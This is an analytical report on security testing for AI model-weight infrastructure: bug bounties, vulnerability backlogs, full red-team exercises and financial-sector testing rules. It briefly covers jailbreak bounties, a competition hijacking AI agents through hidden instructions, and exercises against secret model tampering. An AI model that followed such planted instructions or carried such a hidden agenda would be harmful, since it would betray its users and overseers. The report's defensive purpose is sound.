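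Researchers may also exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and they may not keep any data. Suppose someone finds a leaked password that opens an internal service at the imagined cluster. They can prove that the password works, but they aren't allowed to explore the service to see whether it leads to the weights. A red team could follow the same route all the way to a dummy file. The bounty's rule sensibly limits strangers' access to the storage network, but it also means that a bounty usually tests only the first steps of a theft.

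### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for

In March 2025, OpenAI raised the top payment in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, according to *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025). A separate safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for problems such as AI agents taking harmful actions, SecurityWeek reported. OpenAI also runs a private programme for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar programme.

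Google started a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) lists the program's main payments.

| Programme | What it covers | Top payment | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Infrastructure and products | $100,000 | Model safety problems, which go to other programmes |
| OpenAI, safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, account integrity | $7,500 | Jailbreaks |
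| OpenAI, biology (private) | Jailbreaks that defeat all of a set of biological safety tests | $50,000 | Other model behaviour |
| Anthropic, security | Infrastructure and code | Not stated in the rules | Physical intrusion, insiders, phishing, denial of service, model content |
| Anthropic, safeguards (2025) | Jailbreaks that work across many questions about weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 | Other model behaviour |
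| Google, AI products | Search, Gemini, Gmail and similar services | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Jailbreaks |

The OpenAI and Anthropic bug bounty programmes include "infrastructure", but outside researchers may test only part of it. Anthropic excludes physical intrusion, attacks involving insiders, such as bribery, and deceptive emails. OpenAI covers some of what outside researchers cannot test by hiring SpecterOps, a security company, to carry out continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems.

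The payments are also a poor guide to what a thief could gain. McDade reports that Google pays at most $5,000 for a way to steal a model, a quarter of its top payment for a way to make a product take actions its user did not want. No bounty could match the value of frontier model weights to a hostile state, but most researchers would never sell to one, so a bounty only has to pay enough to compete with other legal work.

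Under its bug bounty rules, Anthropic treats flaws in a new feature as "non-core" for the first month after a preview or beta release, which presumably means lower payments. That spares staff a rush of reports about unfinished work, but it also weakens the incentive to look when the code is newest, which is a drawback for systems that change fast.

### Do higher payments find more flaws?

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. It found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly, and that higher payments can hardly offset this decline. Researchers therefore have a strong reason to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws have not yet been found. A developer that opens a bounty should expect a rush of reports followed by a decline, even if its systems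 are no safer.

A fast-changing cluster might suffer less from this decline because every new service brings new flaws that are easy to find. But researchers have to know about the service and have permission to test it, so changes deep inside the cluster won't attract them.

*Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimated that a 10 percent increase in payments brought only about 1 to 2 percent more valid reports, which suggests that many researchers care more about reputation, learning or the challenge than about money. If the same relationship held for a fivefold increase like OpenAI's, valid reports would rise by 17 to 38 percent. That is a rough guide at best, because OpenAI raised only its maximum payment.

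The number of reports may also be the wrong measure. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found that Google received more high-value reports after it increased some rewards by up to 200 percent in July 2024. Experienced researchers shifted to the better-paid flaws, and skilled newcomers joined. Higher rewards may therefore do more to direct effort than to increase it, which would suit a developer that cares far more about one flaw that exposes its model weights than about a hundred minor ones.

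Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records more than $17 million in payments to over 700 researchers that year, an average of roughly $24,000 each. Google also concentrates effort by inviting researchers to live events. An AI event in Tokyo produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards, while a cloud event in California produced 130 reports and $1.6 million. A developer could hold a similar event for a copy of its cluster's login system, giving vetted researchers much wider permissions than a public bounty allows.

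### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its bug bounty received no serious reports last quarter. The developer's systems may be secure, or nobody capable may have looked for flaws. The developer knows how many reports it received, but usually not how many hours people spent searching without success.

A lack of reports can be much stronger evidence of security when researchers have searched hard. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a serious flaw exists within the bounty's scope, and researchers report none. If their search had a 90 percent chance of finding such a flaw, the chance that one exists falls to about 9 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the regulator's estimate barely changes, to about 47 percent.

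A competition can record attackers' effort much better than a bug bounty can. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped to analyse a competition in which participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, an average of around 600 each. Participants found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models, and attacks succeeded much more often on some models than on others.

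If testers count attempts, they can estimate an upper limit on the success rate even when every attempt fails. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below one in 1,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Real attempts are not independent, since people copy each other's ideas, and the figure applies only to attackers of similar skill. The competition tested models, so its results don't show how hard it is to break into a cluster. But a regulator could ask for the same records from an infrastructure test: who took part, how long they worked, what they tried and how far they got.

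### More reports than people can check

Companies and researchers record publicly known software flaws as CVEs, entries in a shared international catalogue. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Many of these flaws are in software that an AI cluster would never use, but the total shows how quickly searching for flaws has become easier.

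Bug bounties have also had trouble with the volume of automated reports. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty, which had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw. Google said that automated submissions were increasing and that the "vast majority" of them were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The pause lasts until 2027 and does not affect Google's other bounties. Anthropic still accepts reports that AI helped to write, but may close those that describe a false or purely theoretical flaw.

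Accurate reports can overwhelm people too. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which its models look for flaws in important software. It keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteer maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) severely criticises the results. As of the ledger's 2 November update, Anthropic had marked 217 flaws as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says the company had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

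It is unfair to compare the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, as VulnCheck does when it calls the result a "staggering failure". The larger number counts everything the models flagged, and reviewers had checked only 6,376 of them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains. The ledger also omits some fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft can patch their own products without appearing in the ledger.

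By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for only about one in eight reported flaws (629 of 5,087), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

Findings pile up before repair begins because people must first check them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the company's human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. The new service sends findings directly to projects that agree to receive them, which moves much of the checking to the maintainers. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of its first 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws. The other nine were awaiting assessment. One project is a small sample, but it shows why a high accuracy rate among human-checked findings may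 not apply to unchecked ones.

### When repair sets the pace

The exposure model assumed that owners repair a weakness as soon as a test finds it. If repair takes R days and a perfect test runs every T days, a weakness lasts T/2 + R days on average. With a repair time of 30 days, the results are:

| Test interval | Average life of a weakness |
|---|---|
| One year | 213 days |
| 30 days | 45 days |
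| One week | 33.5 days |
| One day | 30.5 days |

Moving from weekly to daily tests shortens the time a flaw stays open by three days, while halving the repair time and keeping weekly tests shortens it by 15. Once the test interval is much shorter than the repair time, a developer gets more protection from hiring people to fix flaws than from testing more often.

Repeating a test that already catches every flaw it can detect does not give staff more flaws to fix, but adding a test that catches others does. Suppose a developer can repair 40 serious flaws a month and its tests find 30. It then buys an AI agent that finds the same 30 plus another 20. Repairs rise to 40 a month, and the other ten flaws go onto a waiting list. After a year the list has 120 entries, and a newly found flaw waits three months if staff repair flaws in the order they were found. Once staff are repairing as many flaws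 as they can, more testing adds knowledge but no protection unless it helps them choose better repairs.

AI developers have more control over repair than volunteers do. In April 2026, Anthropic decided its exposure was growing faster than its defences, so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most teams had met their targets by early summer. EconoTimes reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Without knowing how many issues remain or how serious the fixed ones were, a regulator could conclude only that Anthropic can fix many issues when it makes them a priority.

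Some repairs also deal with many flaws at once. Anthropic set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which makes theft harder whichever flaw lets the thief in. Defenders can also slow the arrival of new flaws. When faults in its training environments appeared faster than staff could fix them, Anthropic froze changes to those environments for about a month. Most of these faults concerned how models learn rather than theft, but a cluster's owner could similarly freeze network changes until the repair list is shorter.

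AI can write patches and also find flaws, so repair may speed up. Someone still has to check that a patch works and install it without stopping a training run, which may be the slowest part on a busy cluster.

### A list worth stealing

A list of unfixed flaws with working demonstrations would save an attacker most of the work of breaking in. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read its private records of security flaws and used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. An AI developer's list might be more dangerous because AI agents can record an entire tested route to the weights. Outside testers and the company that runs the bounty may also have copies of the list.

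Others can find the same flaws even if the list stays secret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore cut the usual period before it publishes a flaw from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. VulnCheck's figures also suggest that rediscovery is increasing, as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Part of that rise may reflect the ledger's irregular updates in large batches.

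Stopping the tests would leave the flaws in place for attackers to find. A developer can instead protect its list of flaws about as carefully as the weights, limit who can see full attack routes, and delete working demonstrations once staff have confirmed the repair. It can also wait to search a low-priority system in depth until someone has time to deal with the results.

### Which flaws to fix first

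Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, a share that VulnCheck says has remained stable. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had exploited. A developer with a long list of flaws may therefore be in less danger than the list's length suggests, provided it fixes the right ones.

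Suppose attackers would use 14 out of 1,000 flaws and staff can repair 100 this month. If staff chose at random, they would fix one or two of the 14. If they worked from a ranking that put only half of the 14 in the top 100, they would fix seven with no extra repair work.

Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total rises from 50,000 to 100,000. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), by Google's security researchers, counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. These figures include only attacks that someone noticed, and the best state attackers try hardest to avoid notice.

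*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the affected system is and the harm an attack would do. At an AI cluster, that could put a moderate flaw in the weight storage ahead of a critical one in the office booking system. Ranking flaws one at a time can still leave minor permissions low on the list when together they would give an attacker access to the weights. Red teams and AI agents can help by trying to combine the listed flaws into attack routes, so that staff know which single repair would block the most routes.

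## What can only a full exercise show?

A full exercise is a single test that follows an attack from first approach to attempted theft or sabotage, with the site's own staff responding. It shows whether people, technology and buildings can together stop an attack in time. Continuous methods check many of these parts separately, but they seldom test whether an alarm in one team leads another to act. The argument for testing this coordination is strong, but there is much less published evidence that full exercises find what cheaper tests miss.

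### One theft from start to finish

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants the weights at the imagined cluster and recruits a technician who replaces failed parts there. A real technician plays the thief in an exercise that only a few managers know about, and dummy files stand in for the weights.

| Step in the theft | What could stop it | Do continuous methods test this? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger offers the technician money | The technician or a colleague reports it | Rarely; a red team could make the offer if its rules allow |
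| At 2 a.m. the technician enters with a valid badge and a portable drive | Guards check the work order and the bag | Only if a red team may enter the building |
| The technician logs in to the weight storage with a stolen password | Access rules refuse the request | Yes, red teams and AI agents do |
| The technician starts copying the weights | An alarm goes off | Yes, attack simulation does |
| An analyst sees the alarm | The analyst takes it seriously and wakes a manager | Partly; a red team tests the analyst but seldom the manager |
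| The manager can cut off the storage, but this would halt a training run | The manager gives the order | Almost never |
| The technician walks to the gate | Network staff reach the guards in time | Almost never |

Real attackers combine physical access with hacking. *DORA and TLPT testing*, a Bank of Finland lecture (Buuri, 2026), describes criminals who hid a small computer with a mobile modem behind a cash machine and used it to get into the bank's network. The bank stopped them before they could withdraw money.

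A standing red team could stage the whole theft if it had permission to enter the building and involve managers and guards, but it would then be running a full exercise. The exercise therefore differs from other tests in scope, and developers would run it only occasionally because it takes up so many people.

### Whether the response is fast enough

At two gigabytes a second, copying two terabytes takes about 17 minutes. Suppose the walk to the gate takes another ten. The technician then leaves 27 minutes after the copying starts. The alarm goes off after two minutes. The analyst spends ten minutes ruling out a routine backup, the manager takes 12 to answer the phone and decide, and someone needs five more to find the guards' number and explain whom to stop. The guards get the message after 29 minutes, two minutes after the technician has left.

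A full exercise can reveal failures between teams that separate tests miss. For example, the alarm, the analyst's assessment and the manager's decision could each pass a separate test, while nobody tests the phone call to the guards because no team is responsible for it.

The manager's decision is also hard to test without a full exercise. Suppose a halt costs $1.7 million an hour, as at the two Colossus clusters, and losing the weights would cost $1 billion. If a two-hour halt would prevent the theft, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above 0.34 percent, or about one in 300. The manager should therefore act on weak suspicion. But a manager who has had five false alarms this month, and who will have to explain the lost time to the research team, may wait for better evidence.

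The exercise doesn't have to waste the training time. Exercise controllers can intercept the order after the manager gives it, or let it take effect just after the run has saved a checkpoint.

A discussion exercise costs even less. Banque de France's *ECB concludes cyber resilience stress test* (2024) describes a 2024 test in which the European Central Bank (ECB) gave banks a fictitious scenario where all preventive measures had failed and examined how they would respond and recover. The ECB found that the banks had plans but could improve them. Such a test can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to halt a run. It provides weaker evidence that the person with that authority would use it at 2 a.m., when halting the run would be costly and the alarm might be false.

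### What nuclear and bank exercises have found

Nuclear exercises have exposed coordination problems that don't show in a security plan. For example, NRC inspectors have advised plants on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other, a risk that a marksmanship test would not reveal. The NRC can also rate an exercise indeterminate when guards defeat the attackers by methods not in the plant's plan or training, because a lucky improvisation is poor evidence that the plan works.

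Banks provide the closest comparison for networks. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 threat-led penetration tests on the live systems of UK financial firms. It counts 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per test. The testers exploited:

- unpatched or badly configured systems, and stored data without strong encryption;
- weak passwords, passwords saved in spreadsheets and accounts with too many permissions;
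- monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or failed to notice data leaving;
- networks with too few internal barriers, for example between development and live systems;
- staff who fell for deceptive messages, and helpdesks that did little to check who was asking for help.

The Bank's findings are mixed support for full exercises. A scanner could have found the missing patches and many of the exposed passwords for far less money. The findings about monitoring and helpdesks are better evidence, because they depend on what people do during an attack. The Bank does not report which weaknesses the firms' ordinary tests had already found, so we cannot tell from its results how much the exercises added.

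The test results give a reason to distrust self-assessment. The same firms had rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. Handling threat intelligence is a different skill from stopping an intruder, but a regulator who saw only those scores would have had little idea of what the testers later found.

Authorities and firms had completed more than 100 tests under TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework for threat-led tests, by April 2023, according to the ECB's *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted* (2023). The announcement includes no findings. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, says that over 20 German firms have volunteered for a TIBER test since 2020. Most claims about what the tests reveal come from people who run them. Securify's *The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, for instance, argues that only such a test shows how an organisation behaves under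 pressure and whether it acts on what its tools detect. That is plausible, but Securify sells security testing and illustrates the point with a fictional bank.

DOT&E made the only direct comparison with continuous testing, and it favoured its year-round teams over short military exercises. Those exercises lasted a week or two, while the attack phase of a TIBER test lasts at least 12 weeks, so the result may apply more to short tests than to full ones.

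### Keeping the defenders unaware

TIBER tests are designed to examine a firm's response to an attack as well as its defences. Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* explains that a small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who have to stop the attack do not. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders play through the attack together. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance requires the defenders to list what they detected at each step, so the firm can see where its response broke down.

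If the defenders catch the testers early, the rest of the test can still be useful. Buuri explains that testers keep the equipment for each scenario separate, so that discovering one attack gives no clues to the others. If secrecy is no longer possible, the testers can carry on as planned while the security staff only note what they detect, which still tests the alarms but not anyone's decisions.

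Armed guards have to know about a mock assault in advance, because they might shoot the attackers if they believed it was real. The technician's theft involves no force, so a developer could stage it without warning, provided that someone at the gate could step in if a guard reached for a weapon. An AI developer may therefore need an unannounced exercise for insider and network attacks, and an announced one for armed attack.

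If the developer rents its data centre, the landlord's guards have to take part too. Financial regulators have experience with exercises that involve several organisations. Denmark's financial regulator, the Danish FSA, reports in *Strengthened Preparedness for Cyber-attacks* (2026) that its joint stress test with the central bank and key firms led to concrete plans for a faster collective response.

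### Two proposals for AI developers

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government fund periodic exercises at frontier AI companies. Their main concern is tampering, such as an attacker secretly training a model to serve the attacker's interests. Such an attack usually involves breaking into the developer's systems and then corrupting the model. Few teams are good at both, so teams from US intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data, clusters and development systems, while specialist firms would start with some access and try to corrupt a model.

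One or two companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for frontier developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The results would be classified, but all participating companies would receive anonymised lessons.

Banerjee and Aarne cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools and ordinary equipment to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The defences proved inadequate, and Banerjee and Aarne credit the findings with starting the process that led to US Cyber Command. A dramatic exercise can therefore get leaders to act when a list of flaws might not. Eligible Receiver also shows that when defences are weak, a test can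 be useful without secret state techniques.

Dividing the work is practical, but it loses part of the value of a full exercise. If the specialist firm starts with assumed access, nobody learns whether a real intruder could have got that far, or whether the defenders would have noticed the move from the network to the training data. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving the specialists exactly the access that the intelligence team obtained.

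*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for written specifications for red teams, matched to RAND's attacker classes from OC3 to OC5. The specification for each class would set the length of the test and the team's expertise, size, starting access and permitted attacks, including malware, deception of staff and physical entry. Without such detail, a developer could underfund a test, forbid the most dangerous attacks and still claim to have passed a tough one.

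They also want deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other high-priority ones, followed by a new test to check that each repair works. A specification would also cover weaknesses that the team noticed but failed to exploit, since a better attacker might succeed.

Experts consulted for the paper ranked these specifications second for cost-effectiveness among all its priorities. That ranking deserves some caution because three authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and, as the paper discloses, could profit from the recommendations. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. RAND had independent reviewers check the work with the conflict in mind. The case for detailed specifications is convincing without the ranking, because a weak test can easily meet a vague standard.

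Gekker and colleagues are less committed to periodic testing than Banerjee and Aarne. They suggest that continuous or nearly continuous attacks by government teams may be more valuable than occasional ones, and cite the NRC's resident inspectors as a model. The comparison is imperfect because those inspectors are not security specialists.

### Live system or replica?

Banerjee and Aarne would carry out the model-tampering exercises on a replica, with separate machines, a copy of the training process and representative checkpoints, because an attack on a real training run could corrupt the model irreversibly and waste millions of dollars of computing. They are not sure that a replica is realistic enough.

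Their restriction does not cover the break-in exercises, and the bank tests show that careful testers can attack live systems that people depend on. The choice between a replica and the live cluster can therefore depend on what the exercise is meant to test. A replica is enough to test whether poisoned data would survive training, because that depends mainly on the software and data. It cannot show whether an analyst would wake a manager, since nobody working on a replica believes that real weights are at risk. An exercise that tests the analyst's response should use the live cluster and its normal staff, with dummy weights in the storage.

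Testers can also use a replica to repeat an attack under different conditions. Banerjee and Aarne would start by giving the attackers full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences, then take these advantages away round by round. The round in which defenders start to win shows roughly how much protection they need. Repeating a live exercise this way would be slow, and the defenders would soon learn to expect it.

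### Imitating a state attacker

A typical exercise takes far less effort than a state operation. Sinn (2022), of Germany's central bank, estimated that outside firms spend 145 person-days on one TIBER test, 100 of them on the attack. Banerjee and Aarne describe a standard operation by a leading state group (OC4) as about 100 people working for a year. At 220 working days each, that is 22,000 person-days, about 150 times the total for the TIBER test. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial service can fully simulate the strongest class, OC5.

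Organisers can make up for some of this by giving the testers a head start. In TIBER tests, this "leg-up" might be a working account, access to a building or a hint about where to look. Buuri argues that leg-ups are justified because real attackers have more time to study their target, and because a team stuck at the first barrier learns nothing about the later ones. For OC5 tests, Gekker and colleagues would give testers an insider's passwords, physical access, full knowledge of the systems and the kind of network access that an undiscovered software flaw would allow.

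A test that gives the team a head start, such as a working password, does not show how hard it would be to steal that password. The testers may also move through the network using methods that the monitoring system recognises, whereas a state could use methods that are new to the system. If the team fails to reach the weights even with a head start, that is only modest evidence that a state would fail. If the team succeeds, a state could very probably do the same from that starting point.

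### Few routes and slow results

A single exercise can try only a few of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND lists. TIBER tests simulate three attack scenarios, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Rob Wassink (DNB) on cyber testing*. If attacks would succeed on one in five possible routes, attacks on three routes chosen at random would all fail about 51 percent of the time, and the site would look secure despite its many open routes.

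A developer learns more from the exercise about its response than about its entry points. The technician's theft and a remote break-in start differently, but stopping either may depend on the same analyst, the same manager and the same power to cut off the storage, so fixing a slow phone call helps against both. Testers can also try different routes over time. Buuri notes that testers who spot a better opportunity than the planned one can record it for later, and the Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testing companies between exercises.

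A good result can also reassure people for too long. Central banks try to prevent this by not awarding passes. De Nederlandsche Bank's *Threat Intelligence Based Ethical Red teaming (TIBER)* says that institutions cannot pass or fail, and the Bundesbank counts a test as successful if the participants performed it correctly. This approach is sensible for learning, but managers and customers may still treat a completed test as proof of security.

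The process is also slow for a changing cluster. According to Buuri, a whole TIBER test takes 12 to 18 months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would release at least five new Opus models in that time. After the attack ends, the participants have ten weeks to work out the lessons and another eight to finish the reports before the regulator receives them. If a cluster gains a serious weakness every six months on average, there is an even chance that a new one will appear during those 18 weeks. A developer should therefore start urgent repairs as soon as the testers find a flaw, and treat the final report as a record of how its staff responded rather than a description of the current network.

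Firms may be more likely to act on an exercise's results when they are closely supervised. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) describes a study of the ECB's 2024 stress test, which found that security investment rose mainly among banks under more intense supervision and did not change significantly among banks under less scrutiny. That test involved no live attack, and the closely supervised banks may have differed in other ways, but the finding suggests that an exercise without follow-up may achieve little.

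Close supervision can also make firms less frank during the test, so the Dutch central bank keeps its TIBER team separate from its supervisors. The team does not pass on the results. The tested institution reports them to its supervisor afterwards. A regulator of AI developers could copy this arrangement, but it would need its own way to check that the developer had reported everything and that the repairs worked.

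## How often do existing rules require security tests?

Rules for computer systems that change quickly usually require an attack test about once a year. The EU also requires a much deeper test of its most important financial firms every three years, the same interval at which US nuclear plants are tested. None of the main US or EU rules for AI developers sets an interval for attack tests on the infrastructure that holds model weights.

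### Two kinds of test for European banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer systems of banks, insurers and other financial firms. It requires all but the smallest firms to carry out "appropriate tests" at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function (EUR-Lex). The testers may be employees if they are independent and the firm avoids conflicts of interest. The firm must deal with every issue they find and check that the repairs work.

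The yearly test under DORA does not have to be an attack. The law's list of suitable tests includes penetration tests and source code reviews, but also questionnaires and gap analyses, which compare a firm's arrangements with a standard. Firms have plenty of discretion, but they must choose tests that suit their risks, so a large bank could hardly justify using questionnaires alone.

The most important firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The authority can ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on its risk profile. The NRC, by contrast, cannot let nuclear plants go more than three years between tests, because Congress set that limit.

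The authority approves the scope of the test. After the test, the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings, a repair plan and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then attests that the firm carried out the test properly, and authorities in other EU countries can accept this attestation instead of requiring their own test.

The largest banks must use outside testers every time. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in outside testers for every third test. A firm that tests at the minimum frequency could therefore go nine years between attacks by outside testers, although the team that supplies the intelligence must always be from outside.

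DORA also addresses the kind of restrictions that commercial cloud providers placed on DOT&E's tests. If a test covers systems that a firm rents, the firm must ensure that the provider takes part. When this might harm the provider's other customers, several financial firms can share one test of the provider. AI developers that rent capacity from the same cloud company could share tests in a similar way, so that the company would not have to host a separate attack for each developer.

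### Why a fast-changing bank has a three-year test

The three-year interval seems to depend more on the cost and risk of the tests than on banks staying the same between them, since banks change their software all the time. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, restricts the tests to firms for which they are justified, because they are complex and take place on live systems, where a mistake could crash a critical service or destroy data.

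The rules cover systemically important banks, central securities depositories (which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds), clearing houses, and the largest trading venues and insurers. A payment company is covered if it handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm that meets these criteria if its risks don't justify a test, and can add other firms.

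Each test also needs people who are hard to find. An outside attack team must have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. The authority has to assign a test manager and at least one alternate. To allow for a shortage of qualified testers, the European Commission lets firms hire people who do not meet every requirement in exceptional cases, if they take steps to manage the extra risk.

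The EU rules follow the TIBER framework, whose tests take 12 to 18 months. A firm tested every three years is therefore in some stage of a test for a third to half of the time. If it were tested every year, the next test would often have to start before the last one ended.

The deep test also covers a firm's people and processes, which may change more slowly than its software. This makes a three-year interval easier to justify, as long as the yearly tests catch new technical flaws. At an AI cluster, yearly tests might not catch them soon enough. In the earlier model, the fast-changing cluster was exposed more than half the time even with perfect yearly tests.

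### Yearly tests in US rules

US government standards often leave the testing interval for others to set. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls that many other rules use. Its penetration-testing control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, requires tests at an "organization-defined frequency", so an organisation could choose to test every month or every five years.

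FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, uses its *Rev5 Control Guidance* to set values that the NIST controls leave blank. Cloud providers need a security assessment and a penetration test at least once a year, normally by an accredited outside assessor. FedRAMP's newer approval route, 20x, relies more on persistent validation, meaning automated checks that run repeatedly between assessments.

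Version 4.0.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a penetration test at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to infrastructure or applications. It also requires vulnerability scans, in which software looks for known flaws, every three months and after significant changes. An employee may do the penetration test if they are qualified and independent of the people who run the system.

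The 2017 version of New York's cybersecurity rule for financial firms, 23 NYCRR Part 500, let firms choose between continuous monitoring and periodic testing. Only a firm without effective continuous monitoring needed a penetration test every year and a vulnerability assessment twice a year. A 2023 amendment removed that choice, so firms now need a yearly penetration test however good their monitoring is. They also need automated scans, at intervals based on their own risk assessments and promptly after any material change.

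The amendment is a reason not to let a developer replace attack tests with a monitoring system, although it doesn't prove that continuous monitoring had failed.

| Rule | Interval for attack tests | Other routine checks | Test after a change | Who tests | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, most important firms | Three years, adjustable by the authority | Yearly tests of critical systems | Before every deployment at clearing houses and securities depositories | Outsiders for the largest banks; others may use staff for two tests in three | The authority receives a summary and repair plan |
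| DORA, other firms except the smallest | None fixed | Yearly tests of critical systems, which may include attacks | No specific trigger in the testing chapter | Independent staff or outsiders | The firm |
| FedRAMP | One year | Regular scans; repeated automated checks under 20x | Depends on the size of the change | Accredited outside assessor | FedRAMP and the agencies that use the service |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | One year | Scans every three months | Penetration test and scan after a significant change | Independent staff or outsiders | The firm and whoever assesses its compliance |
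| New York financial rule | One year | Scans at intervals based on risk | Scan after a material change | Qualified staff or outsiders | The firm, whose executives report on compliance each year |

The rules roughly follow the same pattern of yearly tests with more frequent automated checks in between. Only DORA adds an infrequent, in-depth test on a fixed schedule. Many rules also require tests after certain changes, but they differ greatly in which changes count and how thorough the tests must be.

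Some of these rules already apply to AI developers in part. A developer that sells a cloud service to federal agencies needs FedRAMP approval for that service, and one that handles card payments has to follow PCI DSS for the systems involved. Neither rule normally covers a separate cluster used to train the company's next model, so a developer could truthfully advertise yearly penetration tests even if no tester had tried to break into the systems that store its model weights.

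### Which changes should trigger a test?

DORA's strictest trigger requires clearing houses and securities depositories to assess vulnerabilities before they deploy or redeploy any application or infrastructure component that supports a critical or important function. People could not do this by hand at an AI cluster where code changes every hour. An automated assessment might keep up, as Anthropic's automated review of every code change suggests, but it would mostly find shallow flaws.

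PCI DSS requires a full penetration test after a "significant" change. The standard's examples include new hardware, major software upgrades and changes to the boundary of the protected network. A shop might make such a change a few times a year, while an AI developer might make one to its cluster every week. If each test took two weeks, testers would fall further behind every week, and the developer would have an incentive to classify most changes as insignificant.

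FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, lists tests after "larger changes, incidents or upgrades" among DORA's requirements, along with the yearly and three-year tests. Testing after incidents is sensible because a break-in is strong evidence that earlier tests missed something. But the guidance leaves firms to decide what counts as a larger change.

To be useful, a testing rule for an AI cluster would therefore have to list the changes that matter and match each one to a test. For example, replacing a failed accelerator might need only an automated firmware check, while a new connection to the weight storage might need a red-team test. Existing rules include the principle of testing after changes, but they don't provide such a list. They also mostly cover changes the firm makes itself, so a sharp improvement in attackers' tools would not automatically lead to a new test.

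### What binds AI developers in December 2026?

The most direct requirement is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify how they should test that protection. The security chapter of the accompanying code of practice is more specific, and includes outside security reviews and red-teaming of networks and premises. The code sets no fixed interval for these tests, and signing it is voluntary.

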